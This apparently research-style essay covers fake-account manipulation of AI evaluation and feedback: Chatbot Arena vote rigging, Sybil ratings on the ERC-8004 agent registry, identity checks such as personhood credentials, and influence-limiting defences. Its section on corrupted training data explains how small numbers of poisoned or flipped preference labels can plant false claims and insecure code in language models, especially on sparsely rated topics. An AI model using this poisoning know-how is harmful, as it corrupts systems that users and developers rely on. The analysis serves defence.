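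*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank. Each of these votes corresponds to a prompt in the table above, so the comparable figure there is tens of thousands of prompts. The attack gets more from each vote because the models' ratings are all connected, so a vote between two other models can still shift the rating of the one the attacker wants to promote.

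The most striking figure in their paper is "hundreds" of votes, but the main experiments added 20,000, a little over 1% of the total. With those votes, a simple strategy raised the chosen models by about four places on average, and the better strategies raised them by about ten. The chosen models were small, older ones ranked well below the top, and the simulated attacker always knew which models were answering. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, the better strategies gained four to six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

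Both studies show that the ranking was vulnerable if the operator counted the false votes. They don't show how many false votes the live site would have counted, or that anyone had tried to manipulate the ranking. The site's developers took part in the research by Huang and colleagues, and in January 2025 they said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is somewhat reassuring, but careful manipulation would be hard to notice.

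### What the operators did

Before the research began, the site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer had revealed the model's name. After Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, the operators began adding logins and another test to tell people from programs. An older document, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes Sybil attacks as a continuing concern and lists statistical checks and optional logins as planned improvements.

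These measures work mainly by raising the price. Huang and colleagues estimate that with no defences the whole attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. With defences, the cost has three parts:

cost = preparation + (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × price of an action)

Moving a model from second to first took 45,000 prompts in the simulation. If each account is limited to 100 prompts, the attacker needs 450 accounts. The operator needs to both limit each account and make accounts expensive, because an attacker could otherwise open many free accounts or send unlimited prompts from a few. Requiring logins may also change the votes, because some people will behave differently or stay away once they are no longer anonymous.

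Huang and colleagues tested a statistical method that detects attackers by comparing each user's votes with normal voting. It caught a careless simulated attacker, but one who imitated ordinary voters could avoid detection. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made imitation harder, but people who wanted an accurate ranking no longer got one.

Min and colleagues tried filtering out improbable votes. At the strictest setting, the filter discarded any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. The better rigging strategies still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest setting. The filter would also distort a ranking based only on honest votes. If model A really beats model B 75% of the time, the filter discards all of B's wins, and A appears to win every time. Discarding these votes is the same mistake as removing raters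 who disagree with the majority.

Openness also conflicts with security. LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Outsiders can then look for suspicious patterns that the company has missed or would rather not discuss. But in a smaller simulation by Min and colleagues, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, attackers gained about five places on average when they had the past votes, and about three when they had only the published ratings.

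### The ranking in 2026

The reward for a high rank has grown since those studies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site is still free for individuals, and Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month.

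Such a large audience makes false votes a smaller share of the total, but the top scores are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from early September, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points (±5) from 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 points (±4) from 72,099 votes. With a two-point lead, Claude Fable 5 should win 50.3% of comparisons between the two. Roughly 160 extra losses would erase that lead if its opponents were about as strong as it is.

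An informed reader would learn nothing from seeing those two models swap places, because the gap between them is well within the margins of error. IT之家 treats models that close as tied. An attacker would gain less from a small change if the leaderboard displayed ties, but headlines and advertisements usually mention only which model came first.

Newly listed models are easier to move. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, and typically more. Suppose a model has won half of its comparisons against equally rated opponents, and someone adds 100 false wins:

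| Votes the model already has | Rise in its rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 points |
| 10,000 | 3.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points |

The top ten models in the September ranking were within 15 points of each other, so a rise of 32 points would exceed the gap between first and tenth. The margin of error on 1,000 votes is also wide, about 22 points either way, but it accounts only for chance and not for fraud, because it is calculated as if every vote were honest.

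There seems to be no public estimate of how many false votes reach the current ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) examines what happens when votes are dropped, added or flipped in Arena's data and six other datasets. It still describes the robustness of such rankings as poorly understood.

### Reputation scores for AI agents

The company that runs Arena can investigate accounts and delete votes. Reputation systems on public blockchains often have no one who can do this. One of them, ERC-8004, is a protocol that lets AI agents from different organisations find each other and check each other's records before doing business. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone with a blockchain address, except an agent's registered owner or operator, can rate that agent, and raters don't have to prove that they ever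 used it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026. They flagged a large share of the reviewers as Sybils:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
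| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing where each address got its first funds, and they counted addresses that led back to the same source as one coordinated group. This is a reasonable clue, since a person who creates many accounts has to fund them somehow, but a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner. An exchange may be the first funder of thousands of unrelated customers, and a company may set up accounts for its users. They also describe a platform that registered 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. They excluded automated contracts as sources, because these are often shared infrastructure, but they give no error rate for the remaining flags.

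Some of the groups behaved suspiciously. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers who each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those reviewers then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers produced 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total, and most of those ratings had the same score. Xiong and colleagues think these patterns look more like automated reviewing than independent opinions. Automated reviewing isn't always fraud, though, since somebody could run a monitoring service from many addresses.

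Wrong flags would matter more on BNB Smart Chain than on Base. If a third of the flags on Base were wrong, about 60% of its reviewers would still be Sybils. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged share of 59.2% is only 45 of 76 reviewers. If the group of 20 turned out to be legitimate, that share would fall to 33%, and most of the ratings that the researchers removed would have to be restored.

On Ethereum, flagged accounts were most of the reviewers but supplied only about 40% of the ratings, so most agents kept some of their record. Among agents there that offered a service, flagged reviews had affected 81%. Where some other reviews remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by about 16 points. On Base and BNB Smart Chain, the usual result of removing flagged reviews was that no score remained at all. (The figures in the last row of the table come from the paper's summary.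 A separate breakdown in the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, which doesn't change the picture.)

One person can move any agent's score to any level with a single extreme rating, without using fake accounts. This is possible because the standard score is a plain average and the protocol sets almost no limit on how large or small a rating may be. Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 would best protect agents that have many ratings. A single 0 would lower the score of an agent with four ratings of 80 to 64, but the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, would lose less than a tenth of a point.

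Submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. The median Base agent with traceable payments had received about 70 cents, roughly 259 times the cost of a rating there. Xiong and colleagues conclude that manipulation costs less than the business it could win. They found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment that agents there normally receive, so few of the ratings can have come from paying customers.

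This setting has the strongest evidence of actual abuse of the three, but it is unclear whether the false reputations fooled anyone. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration and offered a service, so many of the ratings were for agents that nobody could hire. Xiong and colleagues did not try to determine whether manipulated scores had caused financial losses.

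### Corrupted training data

Rankings display their results, so an attacker can see whether false votes worked. The effect of false ratings on a trained model is harder to predict, and studies give seemingly contradictory answers about how many are needed.

A small number of fake accounts may be enough to change a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters each on simulated user feedback. In a typical experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. The models adopted false claims and insecure programming habits, while their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Hillel and colleagues conclude that an ordinary user could achieve this with a few hundred interactions. They cite earlier work on corrupted training data in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the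 total, so a larger dataset might give no extra protection.

The other answer is that the number has to grow with the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, report a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the number of honest ones. Yang and colleagues studied a different threat, in which the attacker reverses existing labels instead of adding new ones. Reversing a label is more powerful than adding a vote because it takes support from one side and gives it to the other. In the opening example, switching 13 of A's 62 supporters to B would have the same effect as adding 25 false accounts. But it requires access to the stored data, which a person with fake accounts normally lacks.

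For a simplified kind of language model trained with DPO, Yang and colleagues prove a lower limit:

number of reversed labels ≥ pull of the honest data / 2β

The "pull" is the size of the training signal that would push the model away from the attacker's target if all labels were honest. Each honest comparison adds to it, so doubling their number roughly doubles both the pull and the minimum number of labels the attacker must reverse. Sometimes no small set of reversals will work, because the dataset has no comparisons that push in the direction the attacker needs.

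The idea of pull suggests how both answers could be right. Honest ratings counteract false ones only if they concern the same topic. Suppose a company has a million ratings, 10,000 of which concern how politely the assistant should decline a request. False ratings on that topic would have to outweigh those 10,000, or 20,000 if the company doubled its data. But if only five ratings concern an obscure chemical, six false ones outnumber them, whatever the size of the dataset. The number of ratings about a topic would then matter more than the total. No experiment here tested this directly, but it fits the finding that invented subjects, about which a model has no honest ratings, are easy to plant.

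It may also explain why Wu's reversed labels barely lowered a reward model's overall accuracy. A model can score well on average across all topics while being badly wrong about one, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss an attack on a single topic.

These experiments used far less data than a large developer has, and they skipped the screening that a developer might apply. None of them attacked a deployed model. A crowd of users can corrupt a system that learns from them, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but those users acted openly and their accounts need not have been fake.

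### Openness, ratings per item and delay

Most of the difference between these settings comes from who can enter, how many genuine ratings each item has, and how soon a rating takes effect.

| | Arena | ERC-8004 | Training on user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rate | Any visitor who passes the site's checks | Anyone with a blockchain address | Usually anyone with an account |
| Ratings per item | At least 1,000 per model, often tens of thousands | Two to seven per agent on average | Often one per answer |
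| Delay before a rating takes effect | Until the next update of the ranking | Almost none | Until the next version of the model |
| Evidence of manipulation | Simulations; operators knew of no attempts in January 2025 | Coordinated reviewing on a large scale, with an unknown error rate | Experiments on small models |

Fake accounts are far harder to add to a team of hired annotators. To get 25 votes in a team like InstructGPT's, someone would have had to pass the screening test and be hired 25 times. But few people rate each comparison, so a single fake annotator could decide many of them alone.

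A delay between collecting ratings and using them helps the defender if someone checks the ratings in that time. Arena can examine a week's votes before publishing the next ranking, and a company that trains a new model every few months has longer. Cursor, which updates its coding model as often as every five hours, has much less time. With ERC-8004, another agent could read a false score and act on it before any person had seen it.

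The delay also affects how easily false ratings can be corrected. If Arena finds false votes, it can delete them and recalculate the ratings. On a blockchain the ratings stay on the public record, but anyone who uses them can leave out the suspicious ones. A developer who finds false ratings after training can delete them from the dataset, but reliably removing their influence on the model means training again from a version that was not trained on them.

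## Can identity checks give each person one vote?

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments when a US regulator consulted the public on internet rules in 2017. A developer who lets anyone rate its AI risks getting fake ratings in the same way. Limiting each person to one account would remove most of that risk. But the developer can see only accounts and the messages they send, and must work out from these whether 100 accounts belong to 100 people or to one.

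### Proving that two accounts are two people

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, argues that a large open network can't stop one participant from posing as many without a central authority that certifies identities. Douceur was writing about computers that store copies of each other's files. The copies are safe only if they are on different machines, so someone posing as many machines could end up holding all of them. The same argument applies to people who rate an AI's answers.

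Without an authority, a site can test newcomers directly, for example by setting each account a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. Someone with 25 times the computing power can then pass as 25 participants, so the test works only if everyone has similar resources. The site must also test everyone at the same moment. If people can join whenever they like, the owner of one ordinary computer can solve puzzles for one account after another, indefinitely. Testing storage partly avoids this timing problem, because a site can give each account a large file and keep checking that the account still has it. But the file has to fill most of a participant's disk, or one participant could store the files for several accounts.

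The site can also let existing members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for them, three dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like, and so can one person who has passed the direct test three times. False accounts can get in even if every existing member is honest, because members check newcomers at different times. In a community of 100 that requires ten members to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker can give each group of ten members a different name and end up with ten accounts, each sincerely vouched for by ten people. Requiring 50 members would limit the attacker to two accounts, but honest newcomers would also need 50 members to vouch for them.

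Douceur concluded that an open system needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone takes at the same time, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic on a large scale. He also warned that many systems rely on an authority without their designers noticing. For example, a site that allows one account per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and could lose its protection if they changed how they do so.

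If an authority checks people's identities, someone may need to check the authority. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, where they ask "Who verifies the verifier?" Most digital identity systems rely on established institutions, such as national ID issuers, for their legitimacy, so a site that uses these systems is affected by any mistakes or abuses by those institutions.

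### The cost of a free name

A site could judge each account by its record and accept that people will change names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out the resulting losses. In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to every name.

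If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and this is enough to keep nearly everyone honest. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new name and pass as an innocent newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but in a large group one slip or one troublemaker would soon end cooperation for everyone.

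A more robust arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who usually defect against them. Starting again under a new name is then expensive enough to deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the best average payoff is close to:

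1 − α / (2 − α)

Full cooperation would give an average of 1. The best average is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 0.89 when a fifth do. The average loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. On a rating site, the dues might mean ignoring or discounting a new account's ratings, so a first-time user with a serious complaint would count for less than a regular user.

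An entry fee would let the site trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out poorer people. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A rich player gains 1 point by cheating, so a fee that deters them would cost a poor player the equivalent of at least 100 points. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 points from taking part, and so stays away.

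Friedman and Resnick preferred an identifier that each person can get only once per community. Their method works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person seals a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the intermediary's signature copies through onto the pseudonym. The person can then show a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. The method still needs the central authority that Douceur described, but the authority doesn't have to know what anyone does with their pseudonym.

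### Ways to certify a person

Certification methods differ in what they establish and whom a site has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the site must trust | What privacy people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating platform's own checks | Someone controls a phone number, payment card or image of a document | Phone companies, banks and the platform's staff | The platform learns contact details and often a legal name |
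| Government document | A government has recorded this person | The government and whoever inspects the document | Usually name, age and nationality |
| Iris scan | These eyes have not registered before | The maker and operator of the scanner | A measurement of the body that nobody can change after a leak |
| In-person event | One body was in one place at a set time | The organisers of every event | Other people can see who attended |
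| Personhood credential | An issuer believes the holder is a person to whom it has given no other credential | The issuer | Some details at enrolment, very little in use |

A platform's own checks are the easiest to get around. Adler and colleagues note that people can get virtual phone numbers and credit cards, that criminals buy photographs of strangers holding up their passports, and that AI-generated video can pass some live checks. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, a range so wide that the trade's size is clearly uncertain. Paid rating platforms have some extra protection because they must send each payment somewhere, but one person may have several ways to receive money. As of 2026, there seems to be little public evidence on how many duplicate accounts these platforms miss.

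Government documents are harder to obtain in bulk, since getting a passport usually requires dealing with officials in person. A picture of a passport shown online is much weaker evidence. Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reports that the US standards agency NIST, Congress and the Treasury are all promoting cryptographic identity as AI fraud and mass data breaches expose the limits of checking documents. Singal (2026), in *TrustED tests whether Europe’s digital identity model can preserve privacy*, reports that an EU-funded project is testing how the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet can work with privacy-preserving technology.

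World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, is the most prominent biometric system. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of people who have already registered. The person can later show a website that they have registered by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The project itself expected that determined attackers might fool or compromise the Orb, according to its white paper, which Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) quote in *Compressed to 0*. Some governments have restricted the project's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions.

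World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and has expanded since. The World Foundation has raised $52 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*). By October 2026 World was offering its checks to banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People in more than 150 countries can download the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

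In-person events come closest to meeting Douceur's conditions without examining anyone's identity. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed "pseudonym parties", where each attendee receives one online persona. Computing power varies enormously between people, but everyone has one body and can attend only one of several simultaneous events. The organisers close the entrances at a fixed time and give each person one token, without asking for names. However, travelling to an event is inconvenient, and dishonest organisers could hand out extra tokens. The idea has inspired several small projects but remains far less prominent than government wallets or World ID.

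### Credentials that hide the holder

Adler and colleagues call for a broader class of systems, personhood credentials, which could build on any of these methods. A credential works in three stages:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it.
2. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can refuse the holder a second account.
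3. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm from time to time that they still control it.

The pseudonym is different on every site, so sites can't use it to connect a person's accounts, even if they and the issuer pool their records. Sites can still trace people in other ways, such as through their browsers. For preference data, a stable pseudonym could also serve as the account number that Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO requires.

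Such a system wouldn't necessarily give each person one vote. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power and could shut people out. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but someone who qualifies with five issuers can get five. In the earlier vote of 62 to 38, if seven of B's 38 supporters each used five credentials, they would add 28 votes and B would win 66 to 62. A site can avoid this by accepting credentials from only one issuer, but then nobody can rate without that issuer's approval.

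Personhood credentials are not yet standard on the internet. British Columbia issued something similar in 2024, and *Clear Human Web* (November 2026) discusses the related idea of a web where a person vouches for every program that connects to a site.

### Real people with rented accounts

Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 to give each person one vote and one reward, provides the best evidence of what happens after an identity check succeeds. Everyone had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes and repeat the test every one to three weeks. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots created accounts this way up to May 2022. A few unusually quick people may have held two or three accounts. Today's AI models might well solve such puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the same test would work now.

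Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by making them risky to buy. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing.

This protection didn't prevent people from renting out accounts. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every few weeks. Operators realised they could recruit people to solve the puzzles, then keep the accounts' secret keys and collect the earnings themselves. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19%.

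Ohlhaver and colleagues identified these operators from the public record of transactions, examining all 31 groups that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In every group, different accounts transacted at the same moment or one after another, and the accounts sent money to the operator. Payments between groups showed that some shared an operator, so there were 23 operators in total. Operators in Russia and Indonesia, who together held about 14% of Idena's accounts, openly confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Another operator, in Egypt, had used children.

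Sharing a key doesn't prove that the account holder was exploited, since some people might willingly let a trusted operator manage their account. Ohlhaver and colleagues think exploitation is more likely because they found no operators advertising such a service and no customers complaining about one. That is fairly weak evidence, but one operator controlled many accounts whether or not the holders were exploited. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. Nikulin had a reason to play down the problem, but also a reason to justify the different design that Idena adopted afterwards.

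Idena did limit the operators' votes. From 2021, an operator could openly combine accounts into a pool, which made the accounts cheaper to run but left the whole pool with one vote. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Most operators apparently cared more about the rewards than the votes. Someone trying to sway a ranking or a model would want the votes, so they would have no reason to declare a pool.

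Idena's earnings give a rough idea of what it might cost to rent verified people. The earlier attack on Chatbot Arena needed 450 accounts, with 100 prompts each, to move a model from second place to first. If each account cost $2 to $14 to rent, the total would be $900 to $6,300. Prices would probably be higher in richer countries, or if people had more to lose by lending their identity.

Adler and colleagues foresaw this and warned of "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and then hand their accounts to bots. They propose regular re-authentication and limits on how many accounts each credential can open. They also suggest making a lost or stolen credential easy to recover, so a thief can't count on keeping it for long. But if replacements are too easy to get, one person may obtain several. Idena's experience suggests that re-authentication discourages people from selling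 accounts more than from renting them out, because someone who rents out an account can come back for the next test. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of World ID and similar systems hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

### What a perfect check would leave open

Even if every account belonged to a different person and nobody sold or lent one, a verified account wouldn't show who did the rating. Its owner could paste in a chatbot's answer. Some identity systems may make this more common, because their designers want verified people to be able to authorise AI agents to act for them. Adler and colleagues see such authorisation as a way to hold somebody responsible for an agent's behaviour. That makes sense for a shopping assistant, but a developer who wants human judgements would have to forbid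 delegation, and couldn't tell from a credential whether someone had broken the rule.

Verified people may not judge independently either. An employer, a campaign or an online community can persuade many real people to vote the same way. If one organiser directs 40 of 100 verified votes to B, A needs more than 50 of the other 60 (about 83%) to win. With the usual 62% support among those 60, A would get about 37 votes and lose. Some of this coordination is legitimate, since people with a shared interest are entitled to organise, but an identity check can't distinguish a campaign from a bribe because the voters are real in both cases.

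A basic credential also doesn't show whether its holder belongs to the population whose approval the developer wants. Someone in Canada could help decide how an assistant should discuss American elections. Holders could add credentials for facts such as where they live, and prove those facts without giving their names. This would help enforce quotas for age or residence, but it would do little for religion or political views, which official records often don't contain. Each added fact also makes a person easier to identify. A country may have thousands of verified raters, but only one of them may be a 70-year-old from a particular village.

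### People who can't or won't be verified

About 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official identity document, according to a figure Adler and colleagues cite. An estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find frequent checks difficult. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Other people could pass a check but don't want their eyes scanned, or don't believe their ratings will stay anonymous.

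Excluding these people can change the result if their opinions differ from everyone else's. In the earlier example, 60% of people belonged to group X, 40% belonged to group Y, and 62% of all people preferred answer A. If half of group X can't get a credential, only 30 people from X remain for every 40 from Y. Support for A then falls to (0.9 × 30 + 0.2 × 40) / 70 = 50%, so A loses its lead even though nobody submitted a false rating.

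Adler and colleagues reply that the current system excludes people too. A well-designed credential might be easier to get than existing digital identities, so some people could gain access to services they can't use now. Having several issuers would help those who lack one kind of document or distrust one institution. They also suggest making credentials optional, so that people without one can still use the basic service. If nothing replaces today's failing checks, they expect services to adopt more intrusive ones that link people's legal names to everything they do online.

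These are good reasons to prefer personhood credentials to passport scans, but making the credentials optional works less well for ratings than for access to a website. The developer has to decide whether unverified ratings count. If they count fully, an attacker will skip verification, and if they don't count at all, the credential is compulsory for anyone who wants their ratings to count.

A developer could collect ratings from both verified and unverified users and compare them. But if verified raters prefer B and unverified raters prefer A, the cause might be fake accounts supporting A or real supporters of A who couldn't get credentials. To find out, the developer could draw a random sample of the unverified accounts and try to confirm that each belongs to a real person, for example through an interview or a local organisation that knows them. This would be too expensive for millions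 of users but feasible for a few hundred, although people who refused verification to protect their privacy might refuse an interview too.

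## Can a rater's influence be limited without knowing who is behind the account?

Identity checks cost money, shut some people out and don't stop anyone from renting out an account. A developer could instead accept that some accounts are fake and limit how much harm each one can do.

Limiting a rater's influence without knowing who is behind the account is nearly impossible if the developer has only the votes to go on. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out which voting rules, among those that treat all voters alike and all options alike, never reward anyone for using extra accounts and never make anyone worse off for voting. With two options, the most responsive rule of this kind picks an option if every vote favours it, and otherwise flips a coin. Votes of 62 to 38 and 99 to 1 are therefore both decided by a coin toss. With more options, the most responsive rule draws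 two of them at random and applies the same test to that pair. False accounts gain nothing under these rules, but only because the number of votes on each side hardly affects the result.

A rule can respond more to ratings if each extra account costs something. Liad Wagman and Conitzer proposed a fixed limit on how far any account can shift the chances of each outcome. But a fixed limit restricts useful raters as much as useless ones. To treat them differently, a developer needs evidence about which accounts have been useful so far.

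### Earning influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method called the Influence Limiter, which they designed for systems that recommend things such as films or articles. It protects one target user at a time. Suppose the target is Tara:

1. The system predicts whether Tara will like an article and revises the prediction each time another account rates the article.
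2. It records how far each rating moved the prediction.
3. When Tara rates the article herself, the system calculates how much each of those moves reduced or increased the error. An account gains credit for reducing it and loses credit for increasing it.
4. The next time the account rates something, the system shrinks the effect of that rating. The most harm it could do must not exceed the account's credit so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

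In this formula, n is the number of false accounts the designer wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the designer will accept. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01, so 1,000 false accounts can do at most 10 units of net damage in total. If the error on one article can range from 0 to 1, that equals ten completely wrong predictions. The guarantee needs some technical assumptions about the attack, but it holds however few raters are honest.

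Suppose the system gives Tara a 50% chance of liking an article and measures error as the squared distance from the outcome. A new account's rating would normally move the prediction to 60%. If Tara then disliked the article, the error would be 0.36 instead of 0.25, a harm of 0.11. The new account's allowance is only 0.01, so the system lets it move the prediction to just under 51%. If Tara likes the article, the account earns almost 0.01 of credit, which nearly doubles its allowance. After four such successes in a row, its allowance is 0.14 and it can make the full move to 60%.

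An account gets credit only for making Tara's predictions more accurate. If earlier raters have already moved a prediction to the right place, repeating their opinion earns no credit. Resnick and Sami took this idea from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price towards the truth before others do. The rule also means that someone who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

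But the Influence Limiter limits net damage across all items, not the damage to any one of them, so an account can use credit from helpful ratings to do harm later. The account with an allowance of 0.14 could use all of it to mislead Tara. Its earlier ratings reduced the error by 0.13, so the net damage would still be only 0.01. That limit helps little if the earlier articles were trivial and the last one mattered. Resnick and Sami mention a market in which people paid for high ratings on the news site Digg. A seller in such a market could earn credit on articles nobody cares about and use it on the one a client wants to promote.

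The bound also covers only immediate damage, meaning the change a rating makes to the prediction when it arrives. A false rating may also mislead the system later, when the system combines it with other ratings. Resnick and Sami left this problem for future work, but they consider it a bigger threat in recommender systems than in markets, because the algorithms are usually well known and an attacker can calculate how a rating will affect future predictions.

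### What the limit costs

An honest newcomer who knows Tara's taste perfectly can still move her prediction by only one percentage point at first, so the system wastes most of what the newcomer knows. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). The example shows where the logarithm comes from. An account's allowance roughly doubles with each success, so preparing for many more false accounts adds only a few more steps:

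| False accounts the designer prepares for (c = 10) | Starting allowance | Successes in a row before the account can move a prediction from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 14 |

Real raters are sometimes wrong, so they would need longer.

No other method can do fundamentally better. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from every honest rater. Their proof uses false accounts that guess at random. If 1,000 accounts each guess whether Tara will like ten articles, and she likes about half of what she reads, one will probably get all ten right by luck. With a million accounts, one will probably get 20 right. The system therefore has to discount an expert's ratings until their accurate record is too long to be luck, and that length grows with the logarithm of the number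 of accounts.

If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, no track record is long enough to protect the system. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand such an attack, because it would have to ignore everybody. A developer therefore still needs some outside limit on the number of accounts. A loose limit may be enough, because the record a newcomer needs grows slowly as the number of possible accounts rises. In the example, a small fee or a phone check that let through a thousand times too many accounts would add ten successes to an honest newcomer's wait.

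### Relying on a few busy voters

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, offers a stronger defence by assuming that a few honest raters vote on a great many things. It suits sites where each item is either good or bad for a given user. Accounts vote for items they think are good, and the user tries one of the recommended items and reports whether it was good. Her report affects how much the system trusts the accounts that voted for it. But if the accounts she already trusts are helping her enough, DSybil doesn't increase its trust in any account. False accounts therefore can't gain trust by voting for things she would have found anyway.

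Yu and colleagues prove that the number of bad recommendations is at most of order D × log M, even under the worst possible attack. M is the largest number of false accounts voting on any one item. D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%. D was small in the real datasets they examined because the most active users had voted on so many items.

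The DSybil paper tests the system on a year of data from Digg. With up to 10 billion false voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones on each article, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the user had started using DSybil a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had started a month before. The paper concludes that how long honest users stay matters far more than how many there are.

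DSybil is consistent with the limit that Resnick and Sami proved, although it seems to defy it. Its losses also grow with the logarithm of the number of false accounts, so it too needs a way to keep that number finite. Yu and colleagues suggest making each account's computer solve a one-minute puzzle every week once an item attracts a suspicious number of votes. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an attacker would need about a million computers to maintain 10 billion accounts.

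DSybil's drawback is that a handful of very active people may decide most of what everyone sees. It also can't yet handle finer judgements, such as ratings out of five stars, and it needs users who return often enough to report on what they tried.

### A guarantee for every group at once

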